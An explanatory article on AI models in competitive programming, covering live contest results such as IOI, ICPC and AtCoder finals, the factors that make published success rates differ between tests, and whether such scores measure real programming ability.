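The broad order of the ratings is believable, because models that reason at length before answering were far ahead of GPT-4o even when the same group tested both in the same way. o1-mini led by 910 points in CodeElo, and o1 led by 865 in OpenAI's simulated contests. Smaller differences are not safe to interpret. Kimi K2's rating is well below o4-mini's, for example, but one comes from contests with worst-case penalties and the other from a method with no penalties.

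All of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and AI developers have since released much stronger ones. Live contest results better reflect how models perform in 2026.

### Live contests

Live contests use new problems, so contamination is not a concern, and the organisers set the rules before anyone knows how a model will do. The results below are for systems built around one or more models, usually with a program that generates many candidate solutions and chooses among them.

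| Contest | System | System's result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 213 of 600 points, 49th percentile | Ahead of the system |
| AtCoder finals 2025, heuristic division | OpenAI | Second | First |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Sixth | First |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
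| AtCoder finals 2026, heuristic division | OpenAI | First | Second |
| AtCoder finals 2026, algorithm division | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 of 600 points |

At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi had ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, the same as the human contestants. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and used a scoring method to choose which to submit. A year later, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants.

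The ICPC World Finals of September 2025 gave teams of three students five hours to solve 12 problems on one shared computer. OpenAI's system received the same PDF of the problems and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, that the system could run code but had no internet access. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest after nine submissions. If the ninth was the one accepted, the eight failures would have added 160 minutes of penalty time, but the system would have kept its lead because ICPC ranks teams by problems solved before it considers time.

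The best human team at the ICPC finals, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems (AiNews, *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*). Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 in a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

There is no ICPC result for 2026 yet. The Dubai Media Office announced the next finals for 15 to 20 November 2026 in *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but the ICPC website now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

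AtCoder's World Tour Finals have two divisions. Contestants in the algorithm division solve problems with exact answers, as on other judges. Those in the heuristic division compete for the highest score on an open-ended task, such as finding the best schedule they can. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025 after OpenAI's model had led for most of the contest. OpenAI did not compete in the algorithm division that year because its models were not good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

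In 2026 OpenAI's system came first in both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic task that they thought would suit humans, but the system won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score.

The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had five problems and 12 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system had solved three problems after two hours and failed several times on the other two, while no human had solved more than one. It solved the fourth after about three hours and the fifth later. The fifth problem and one of the three that the system solved early were not solved by any human. The system had no internet access. It consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let it use more computing power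 during the contest.

The 2026 IOI, held in Tashkent in August, had nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA's system, a specially trained version of its largest Nemotron model, scored 37 points more than the winner, Xu Qiwen of China. The gold-medal threshold was 361.12 points.

NVIDIA ran the system once during the contest, under the same limits as the contestants, with two five-hour sessions of three problems each, no internet and at most one submission per minute. The system was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, describe the result as an unofficial benchmark.

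The system wrote 1,800 programs for each problem over five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from one another as much as possible. The judge returned a score for each subtask, and the next round's prompt included these scores and the most useful earlier programs. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had made itself and submitted the ten that scored best.

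To write programs faster under the time limit, the NVIDIA team stored the model's parameters at lower precision. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score on the 2025 problems, with one program per problem, from 59.4% to 52.8%. The loss was worth accepting because the system could make up for weaker individual programs by writing more of them.

### What "better than the best human" means

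The strength of the best human contestant varies by contest. The IOI and the ICPC attract extremely strong programmers, but only school and university students can enter, which excludes the best adult competitors. The AtCoder finals come closest to a contest against the best in the world, so OpenAI's 2026 win there is the strongest evidence that a system has overtaken the top human contestants.

The AI systems also had far more computing power than the contestants. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 high-end graphics processors at once, while each contestant had one computer. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe their result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources. Someone who wants a hard problem solved by this afternoon may care about the number of processors only because of the cost, but the contest score is misleading for someone who wants to know how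 a model will do on a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues' general version of the large Nemotron model averaged 304 points on the IOI 2025 problems with one program per problem, well short of the gold threshold of 438.3. With five rounds of submissions it averaged 502.

OpenAI's results from the IOI 2024 show how much the number of attempts can matter. With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have earned about 156 points if its programs had been chosen at random, and it earned 213 when they were chosen carefully. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold. The gap between 156 and 362 comes from the higher submission limit, not from a difference in how well the model understands the problems.

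Making many attempts helps only if at least one of the programs is correct. In OpenAI's simulated contests, all 1,162 of o3's programs failed on many of the hardest problems, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. Better models must account for much of the progress since then. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said on the AtCoder livestream that six months earlier the company's system could not have solved most of the problems in the 2026 final.

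Humans get tired and nervous, and they can work on only one problem at a time. Xu Qiwen said that his first day at the IOI had gone badly and that he was very nervous before the second, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Dębiak's guess about the heuristic final implies that people might match the machine's score if they had several days, in which case part of its lead came from speed. Nobody knows how long people would have needed for the two algorithm problems that no human solved. If a task requires speed, the machine's advantages are real abilities and don't need correcting for. But a seven-hour contest can underrate what a person could solve without a time limit.

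Chance affects both the method's score and the top human score. After the IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran their general method on the same problems five times. It averaged 521.72, but its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below Xu's 498.27. Xu's score is a single result, the highest of nearly 400. The top score in a large field usually reflects some luck, so Xu would probably score lower in an equally hard second contest. Comparing the method's average with the best human score is therefore a fairly strict test, and the average was 23 points higher.

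## Why one model's success rate differs from test to test

Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA found that GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro but scored 66.0% on the 2025 IOI problems and 65.7% on those of the 2025 ICPC World Finals. They ran all three tests with their own software and counted one program per problem, so the differences come from the problems and from how each test awards points. Success rates also depend on who runs the test. Vals AI measured only 69.50% for the same model on LiveCodeBench, which is easier than LiveCodeBench Pro.

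Two published scores for the same model usually come from tests that differ in several ways. Some experiments change only one or two of these factors, which gives a rough estimate of how much each affects the score.

### Ten models on three tests

Ficek and colleagues ran ten models on the three tests. These are seven of them:

| Model, one program per problem | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
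|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.8% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.8% | 32.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.7% | 45.8% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 37.2% | 42.0% | 45.6% |

The ranking of the models changes from test to test. GLM 5.2 comes first on the IOI and LiveCodeBench Pro, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beats it on the ICPC. Nemotron-3-Ultra leads DeepSeek V4 Flash by 3.1 points on LiveCodeBench Pro but trails it by 9.8 points on the IOI. Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, tie on the IOI, but GPT-OSS-120B leads by 13.8 points on the ICPC.

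Some of these reversals mean little. The ICPC set has only 12 problems, of which GLM 5.2 solved 7.9 on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.4. Ficek and colleagues averaged the IOI and ICPC results over 1,000 runs, which removes nearly all the luck in individual programs but none of the luck in which problems the organisers set. A gap of half a problem could easily reverse at the next finals. The gap of 1.7 problems between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B is better evidence of a real difference.

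### How hard the problems are

Yang and colleagues reported the results of their model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, by difficulty. On the LiveCodeBench Pro problems from April to July 2025, it solved 87.0% of the easy problems, 27.6% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The published percentages fit a split of 97 easy, 57 medium and 13 hard problems in the set of 167, so the model solved about 60% overall. With the same success rate at each level, it would have solved about 38% of a set divided equally among the three levels.

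The mix of problems can also determine which of two models scores higher. On the problems from January to April 2025, Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved 88.1% of the easy problems and o4-mini solved 85.4%, but o4-mini led on the medium ones by 51.7% to 39.2%. At these rates, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores higher on a mix of easy and medium problems only if fewer than about 18% are medium. The exact threshold is uncertain, because a lead of 2.7 points on 89 easy problems may be chance. About 40% of the problems in that period were medium, so o4-mini scored higher overall. On LiveCodeBench, which is easier, Nemotron-Cascade 2 led by 87.2% to 80.2%.

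This is why Zheng and colleagues, with their difficulty-adjusted rating, treat a raw success rate as only the first step in judging a model.

### Points for part of a solution

The IOI gives points for subtasks, while the ICPC and LiveCodeBench Pro count only programs that pass every test, so the same results can give very different success rates. With many attempts, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 39, 88.53, 100, 100, 28.75 and 83 on the six problems of the IOI 2025. Its total was 439.28 out of 600, or 73%, just above the gold-medal threshold. Under the ICPC rule, it would have solved two of the six problems, or 33%.

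Under IOI rules, a contestant's score for a problem is the sum of their best results on each subtask across all submissions. If one program passes only two subtasks worth 15 points each, and another passes only one worth 25, the contestant scores 55 points, although neither program earned more than 30. Extra attempts can therefore raise the score even when none of them solves the whole problem.

GLM 5.2 scored lower on the IOI than on LiveCodeBench Pro, even though only the IOI gives partial credit. The IOI problems must therefore have been much harder for it.

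### More attempts

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval when it wrote one program per problem and 70.2% when it wrote a hundred. (Chen and colleagues give 70.2% in their summary but 72.3% in their results table.) If it had a 28.8% chance on every problem, a hundred tries would have solved practically all of them, so there must have been about 50 problems that it almost never solved.

Ficek and colleagues measured the same effect on IOI 2025 with their two specially trained models, the small Nano-CC and the much larger Ultra-CC. The scores are out of 600.

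| Programs written per problem | Programs submitted | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 291 | 304 |
| 200 | 10 | 361 | 344 |
| 200 | 200 | 461 | 505 |
| Up to 1,000, in five rounds with feedback | 50 | 468 | 502 |

Nano-CC scored 291 points with one program and 170 more with 200. Before its special training, the same model scored 130 with one program and 272 with 200, so using 200 programs instead of one raised its score almost as much as the training did.

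The larger model leads by 13 points when each model submits one program, trails by 17 when each submits ten out of 200, and leads by 34 after five rounds. The 17-point gap comes from only five runs and may be partly due to chance. Still, a tester who stopped after one round would have ranked the other model higher.

Comparisons with people often give the model several attempts. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro solve few problems in a single attempt, but they reach medal scores on past IOI problems with the highest score from five responses.

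### Feedback between attempts

The last two rows of the table partly separate the effect of feedback from that of the number of attempts. With feedback after each round, Nano-CC matched the score of 200 graded programs using 50 submissions, but it wrote up to five times as many programs. Feedback and careful selection reduced the number of submissions, which the IOI limits, but took more computing time.

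The value of feedback depends on how much information the judge returns. The IOI judge returns a score for every subtask, and Ultra-CC gained 158 points between the first round and the fifth. The ICPC judge only accepts or rejects a solution, and Ultra-CC went from solving 9.0 problems to solving 9.6 after two rounds, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a bare rejection gives the model too little information to improve its solution.

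A model can also get feedback by running its own code, without a judge. Yang and colleagues let Nemotron-Cascade 2 run Python up to 100 times before it answered. This added 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.3 on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, but 9.2 on the medium ones, where the model had more failures to fix.

A published "single attempt" can therefore involve a lot of work before the program is submitted. Gao and colleagues built a system in which copies of one model plan a solution, write it in stages, share notes and, where possible, run the sample tests. The system submits one program per problem, so its score looks like an ordinary single-attempt score.

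| Model on 100 hard LiveCodeBench problems | One reply | Several copies working together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% |

The system wrote about three times as much text as a single reply but did not help every model. With reasoning switched on, Kimi K3 scored 86% both in the system and with a single reply. Qwen3.6-35B did worse in the system when reasoning was switched off. On one problem, the copies of Qwen3.6-35B found the right optimisation but rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower method.

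### Length of reasoning

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tester can switch this off or limit it. Vals AI tested 12 models on LiveCodeBench with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score in 11 of the 12 pairs, by 1 to 38 points. The table shows eight of the pairs.

| Model | With reasoning | Without | Tokens per problem, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
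| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.64% | 42.62% | 8,260 and 1,360 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 78.97% | 46.09% | 9,410 and 2,430 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 58.37% | 36.31% | 9,150 and 844 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.69% | 69.86% | 8,730 and 1,820 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.67% | 75.03% | 13,470 and 1,530 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.46% | 64.56% | 5,330 and 1,240 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025 | 76.21% | 75.06% | 13,310 and 13,190 |
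| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.87% | 56.94% | 1,330 and 5,220 |

The token counts help explain the two Gemini rows. The September model wrote as much with reasoning "off" as with it on, so the setting probably changed very little. The April model wrote a quarter as much in its "thinking" run as in its other run, and scored lower in the "thinking" run. The amount of text a model writes may be a better guide to how much it reasoned than the label on the run.

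DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes an effect almost as large as Grok 4.1 Fast's. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 56.8% on LiveCodeBench without reasoning, 89.8% in its "high" mode and 93.5% in its "max" mode. The limit on text length also rose, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 and then 384,000, so the gains come from both the mode and the longer limit.

A change in reasoning effort can affect the success rate more than a change of model. In *Multi-LCB*, GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.0% on recent Python problems at low effort and 71.1% at medium effort. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 63.6% at medium effort, which is higher than the larger model's score at low effort.

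A length limit can also make a nearly finished answer fail. When Gao and colleagues capped replies at 128,000 tokens, 150 of the 500 replies from Qwen3.8-27B hit the cap, and 35 contained no code. Increasing the cap to 250,000 tokens raised the success rate by 3.2 points. The higher cap did not help in eight cases where the model became unstable and never produced code, including one where it repeated a short phrase about the letters of an alphabet 7,743 times.

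### The wording of the prompt

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three IOI problems, with nine different prompts for each. One prompt was as short as possible, another explained the task as if to a student, and a third told the model it was competing against other solvers. GPT-5.5 answered each prompt nine times at medium reasoning effort, and each answer counted as one submission.

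| IOI problem | Lowest and highest prompt average | Average over all prompts | Average contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge, 2022 | 57.7 and 79.4 | 67.0 | 38.4 |
| Message, 2024 | 29.0 and 36.3 | 30.9 | 37 to 38 |
| Migrations, 2025 | 18.7 and 34.2 | 24.9 | 37 to 38 |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than the average contestant on the oldest of the three problems and lower on the other two. Alarifi and Alam note that solutions to the oldest problem have been online for longer, but three problems are too few to tell whether that caused the difference.

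The prompt mattered most on *Prisoner Challenge*. Gold medallists averaged 77.3, and GPT-5.5 scored just above that with the competitive prompt and about 20 points below it with the teaching prompt. After a correction for testing several tasks, the differences between prompts were statistically significant only on this one of the three problems. On *Migrations*, they could easily be chance. Each style had only one prompt per problem, so the study can't show that competitive wording works better in general.

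The comparison with contestants is much less even than it looks, because contestants had five hours for three problems and up to 50 submissions per problem, with a score after each submission. Ficek and colleagues' Nano-CC gained 177 points out of 600, or about 30 per problem, when it was allowed 50 submissions with feedback instead of one program. If GPT-5.5 gained as much per problem, it would easily pass the average contestant on both *Message* and *Migrations*.

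### The programming language

*Multi-LCB* has the same LiveCodeBench problems in 12 programming languages, so a difference in a model's scores can't come from the choice of problems.

| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 74.0% | 75.8% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

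The Qwen model leads GPT-OSS-120B by three points in Python and trails by 23 in Rust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which *Multi-LCB* describes as lacking explicit training in several languages, can hardly write a working Rust program. Across all 24 models tested, the average success rate was highest in Python, at 48%, even though Python is one of the slower languages and every program had the same six-second limit per test. This suggests that the amount of training in a language matters more here than the language's speed.

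LiveCodeBench requires solutions in Python, and LiveCodeBench Pro requires them in C++. The three strongest models in *Multi-LCB* did slightly better in C++ than in Python. For models like these, the language probably explains little of the difference in success rate between the two tests, but it could explain a lot for a model trained mostly on Python.

### Who ran the test

*Multi-LCB* also tried to reproduce 17 published LiveCodeBench results in Python, most of them from model pages or developers' reports. Its scores were lower in 16 cases and 3.2 points lower on average across all 17. The small Qwen3-8B scored 49.1%, against a published 57.5%. The paper attributes the gaps to natural variation, but chance should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, and would then lower at least 16 of 17 only about once in 7,000 tries.

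A more likely reason is that the team used one temperature, 0.2, for every model, while developers choose settings that suit their own models. Yang and colleagues used 1.0 for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and DeepSeek used 1.0 for its reasoning tests. Developers may also be more likely to publish a good run than a bad one.

The dates of the problems matter about as much. With the same software, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 61.0% of the problems from October 2024 to February 2025 and 55.0% of those from February to May 2025. The newer problems may be harder, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. In either case, comparing its first score with another model's score on the newer problems would favor Qwen3-30B-A3B by six points.

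DeepSeek's report compares its own model with three rivals on LiveCodeBench, and Vals AI tested the same four.

| Model | DeepSeek's report | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max mode | 93.5% | 87.48% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 88.48% | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.6% | 86.77% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% | 84.68% | 4.1 |

DeepSeek's model comes first in DeepSeek's report and second in the Vals AI results. Vals AI lists it only as "DeepSeek V4", without a version or mode. It is probably the Pro model, because the price matches that of a later V4 Pro, and it wrote 28,000 tokens per problem, which rules out the mode without reasoning. If Vals AI used "high" instead of "max", the matching figure from DeepSeek is 89.8%, and the gap between the two sources shrinks from 6.0 points to 2.3, close to the gaps for the other three models. Different problem dates, length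 limits or graders could explain a shift of about three points for all four models.

A faulty grader can lower one model's score more than another's. Gao and colleagues found that LiveCodeBench's standard grader mishandled one harmless way of reading input, returning the first line again each time a program tried to read the next one. Of 5,425 programs from six models, 371 read input this way, and the grader failed 86% of them, against 18% of the rest. Claude Fable 5 never read input this way, so fixing the fault added nothing to its score, but it added 8.4 points to GPT-5.6 Terra's. After Gao and colleagues also fixed the grading of problems with several right answers, Terra's score had risen from 69.8% to 80.8% and Fable 5's from 87.4% to 90.4%. Fable 5's lead had shrunk from 17.6 points to 9.6, mostly because of the input fix.

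A model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Gao and colleagues ran some open models through a gateway that passes each request to one of several providers, and this routing caused most of the variation between runs. Some providers cut replies short, and the gateway does not guarantee that they all run the same version of a model. A lower-precision version can do noticeably worse, as NVIDIA's model did when the team lowered its precision to make it faster for the IOI 2026.

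A single table can mix scores obtained under different conditions. According to the footnotes to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, some rival models' scores came from public leaderboards, and where a rival had two scores, the higher one used many attempts. Yang and colleagues used other developers' official scores where available and ran the remaining models themselves.

### Checking two published scores

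Yang and colleagues report a LiveCodeBench score of 87.2% for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a small NVIDIA model, while *Multi-LCB* reports 71.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. Because the scores come from different papers, the 16-point gap may not reflect a real difference between the models.

| What to check | Nemotron-Cascade 2, 87.2% | GPT-OSS-120B, 71.1% | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the problems | August 2024 to May 2025 | February to May 2025 | No |
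| Scoring rule | Must pass every test | Must pass every test | Yes |
| Attempts | One, averaged over 8 runs | One, averaged over 10 runs | Yes |
| Language | Python | Python | Yes |
| Reasoning | On, up to 128,000 tokens | Medium effort | No |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Tester | The model's developer | An outside team | No |

The three matching rows rule out some explanations, but any of the remaining differences could account for several points. Changing the dates alone shifted Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by six points. Going from low to medium effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 15 points, so high effort might add several more.

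The best way to compare the two models is to find one test that includes both. Yang and colleagues also list GPT-OSS-120B, with a success rate of 87.0% on the same problems at high effort. The 16-point lead shrinks to 0.2 points, which is far too small to be meaningful on 454 problems.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, the two models are also close in Yang and colleagues' results, with about 62% for GPT-OSS-120B and 60% for Nemotron-Cascade 2 when the levels are weighted by the number of problems from April to July 2025. But in Ficek and colleagues' table, GPT-OSS-120B leads by 66.4% to 45.6%. Harder problems can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B scored higher in that table than in Yang and colleagues' results, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored much lower. Settings that suited one model better than the other seem more likely. The safest reading is that Nemotron-Cascade 2 can match GPT-OSS-120B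 with its own developers' settings but may fall well behind with someone else's.

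## Whether these scores measure programming ability

People who read that a model solves 90% of a set of programming problems often conclude that it can program. That conclusion only follows if all of these are true:

- The verdicts are sound, so accepted programs are nearly always correct.
- The problems are new to the model.
- The problems are a fair sample of the tasks that the score stands for.
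- Solving them takes the skill that the reader has in mind.
- That skill carries over to other programming work.

Testers can get fairly reliable verdicts by using an official judge or a large test suite, and they can avoid most contamination by using problems published after the model's training cutoff. Researchers have done much less to check whether the problems are a fair sample, which skill they test and how far that skill carries over to other programming. A score can be misleading on any of these points even if every verdict is correct.

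### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. They call such a quantity a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and the last column of the table below applies them to programming tests.

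| Kind of validity | What it requires | Evidence for a programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a reasonable measure | Programmers agree that the problems involve programming |
| Content | The tasks cover all the important parts of the ability | A list of what programmers do, with problems for each part |
| Ecological | The test is relevant to real settings | Problems that resemble work on actual projects |
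| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | Models with higher scores go on to do better work in companies |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models rank alike on contest problems and on bug fixing |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities | Models rank differently on contest problems and on history questions |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses convergent and discriminant validity with the equation x = Lf + e, where x is a list of scores on different tests and f is a shorter list of underlying abilities that nobody can observe. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is everything else that affects the scores, such as luck and the quirks of a particular test.

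Suppose two programming tests depend on a single ability, with standardized loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. If their errors are unrelated, the scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A history test should not correlate with either of them if it depends on a separate, unrelated ability. If it correlates with both at 0.7, the programming tests are probably measuring something much broader than programming.

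### How test makers check their tests

Few makers of programming tests collect evidence of this kind, and many skip simpler checks. The current version of *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 672 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025. An earlier version covered 572, and its figures are still cited, for example in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025).

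| What the benchmark's makers did not do | 572 benchmarks | 672 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Consider test coverage (how much of a program's code the tests run) | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Deal with contamination | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| Repeat the runs to allow for randomness | 64.0% | 66.1% |

These shares probably overstate the neglect a little. The annotators worked from the published papers, so a team that checked for contamination without mentioning it counts as not having checked. The coverage figure also seems to apply to fewer than all 672 benchmarks. Cao and colleagues count 123 benchmarks from 2025 whose developers ignored coverage, nearly as many as in all earlier years together. The total is therefore about 250, which is 82.5% of roughly 300 benchmarks, presumably the ones that come with tests. Practice is improving in some ways, since the number of benchmarks checked by hand rose from 84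 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

Missing coverage and contamination checks mostly cast doubt on the verdicts and on whether the problems are new. A smaller finding in the same survey bears more directly on construct validity. Cao and colleagues closely examined 30 benchmarks, mainly the most cited ones for the five most common coding tasks. Seven did not state the intended use of the model, and six did not state which ability they were meant to measure, so nobody can check whether those six measure it.

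Baltes and 21 other software engineering researchers conclude that neither pass@k nor HumanEval has had its construct validity rigorously tested with empirical evidence. They think researchers adopted both because they look reasonable and are convenient. This seems right, though either measure may still turn out to be a good one. Chen and colleagues, who created HumanEval, claimed less for it than many of its users do. They wrote that it assesses "language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms, and simple mathematics", which is much narrower than programming ability as a whole.

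### Whether the sample is fair

Whether a sample is fair depends on the larger collection it is meant to represent. LiveCodeBench is a reasonable sample of recent problems on the three sites it draws on. MHPP is not a fair sample of short Python problems, because its problems were selected from types that models got wrong.

There is no complete list of programming tasks to sample from. Test makers instead use tasks that are easy to collect and grade, which favours small, self-contained ones.

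Suppose a shop owner complains that the accounts program sometimes skips an invoice number. The owner hasn't considered whether a cancelled invoice counts as missing, so the programmer has to ask. The programmer then has to find the code that assigns the numbers, fix it without breaking the tax report that relies on them, and keep it easy for a colleague to change next year. An online-judge problem would test only the calculation involved, the *Missing Number* exercise, which takes a few lines.

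Models often failed on the beginners' problem descriptions in *StudentEval*, so a high score on clearly described problems does not guarantee a high score on unclear ones. HumanEval has no debugging, no tasks that span several files and no existing code to work with, and Baltes and colleagues note that such tasks dominate real software engineering. Test makers are starting to cover this kind of work. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, the number of new benchmarks built around whole projects rose from 35 in 2024 to 97 in 2025.

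Small programming problems can't show whether a model's code stays maintainable, because nobody edits the solutions afterwards. In SlopCodeBench, one of the benchmarks described in Kadam's review, agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and in most runs the code became wordier and its structure got worse. Telling the agents to write clean code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. Small problems also leave out work with other people, such as agreeing on a design or reviewing a colleague's code.

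Pass@k is also the wrong measure for someone who needs a model to succeed every time, such as a company that lets a model answer customers without supervision. Baltes and colleagues describe a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@5 is 99.999% but its pass^5 is 0.9^5, or 59%.

The samples are good enough to support claims about short, clearly specified problems, but not claims about programming in general, because they leave out most of the other work it involves.

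### Correct programs and good programs

A judge accepts a correct program even if it is unreadable, easy to attack, or slow but still within the time limit. This matters because correctness and these other qualities don't always go together. Among the results in Kadam's review that reported an improvement, nearly three in ten included no figures for correctness, and in about another quarter correctness stayed the same, fell or was mixed. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve, so most of this literature can't show whether making code better in one way makes it worse in another.

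Other studies in the review measured quality without trying to improve it, and they found large gaps:

| Quality | Finding |
|---|---|
| Readability and style | Static analyzers, programs that inspect code without running it, found issues in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions |
| Speed | GPT-4's code took 3.12 times as long on average as solutions written by people |
| Security | Attacks succeeded on about half of each model's correct programs for web servers |

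The security result is the clearest, because it concerns only programs that had passed tests of whether they worked. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 results are from older models, but in Kadam's own experiments, the leading agents of 2026 still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects.

Kadam also compared thirteen current models and found that the stronger ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. A much higher success rate is therefore some evidence that a model's code is better in other respects, but it doesn't show how good that code is. Researchers at Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, found that models with a higher pass@1 did not reliably have fewer issues in the programs that passed. Both findings may be right, since a link across models of very different strength can disappear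 among a few similar ones.

In the same experiments, nearly every technique for improving code quality lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models with the highest success rates, in one case by 9.94 points. On contest problems from after the models' training cutoffs, none of the techniques changed the success rate by more than chance could explain. Kadam suspects that the HumanEval+ losses are related to contamination and to scores close to the maximum. If so, a tester who relied on HumanEval+ would wrongly conclude that making code cleaner makes it less correct.

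### Finding a method and writing it down

A programmer solving a contest problem has to find a method and then turn it into code. A single verdict covers both steps, so a failure could come from either. Hadhoud and colleagues designed *Idea First, Code Later* to separate the two steps.

The researchers collected 83 problems from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025, which were regional ICPC contests and exams from a competitive programming course at the National University of Singapore. None of the contests was on a major site such as Codeforces, which makes contamination less likely. Each problem came with its full official tests and an editorial, which is an explanation of the method written by the person who set or tested the problem. They had 19 models write one C++ program per problem under three conditions: with only the problem, with an editorial the model had first written itself,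 and with the expert's editorial.

| Model | Problem only | With its own editorial | With the expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.7% | 27.7% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

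Writing an editorial first made no difference on average. A model that has chosen the wrong method will describe that method in its editorial and then follow it. DeepSeek R1 was the main exception, solving 14 more problems.

The expert's editorial, which explains how to solve the problem, helped nearly every model. The average model's failure rate fell from 77% without it to 62% with it, so knowing the method removed only about a fifth of the failures. GPT-5's failures fell by about half, from 27 problems to 14. Even with the editorial, the average model solved only 16.5% of the hardest third of the problems.

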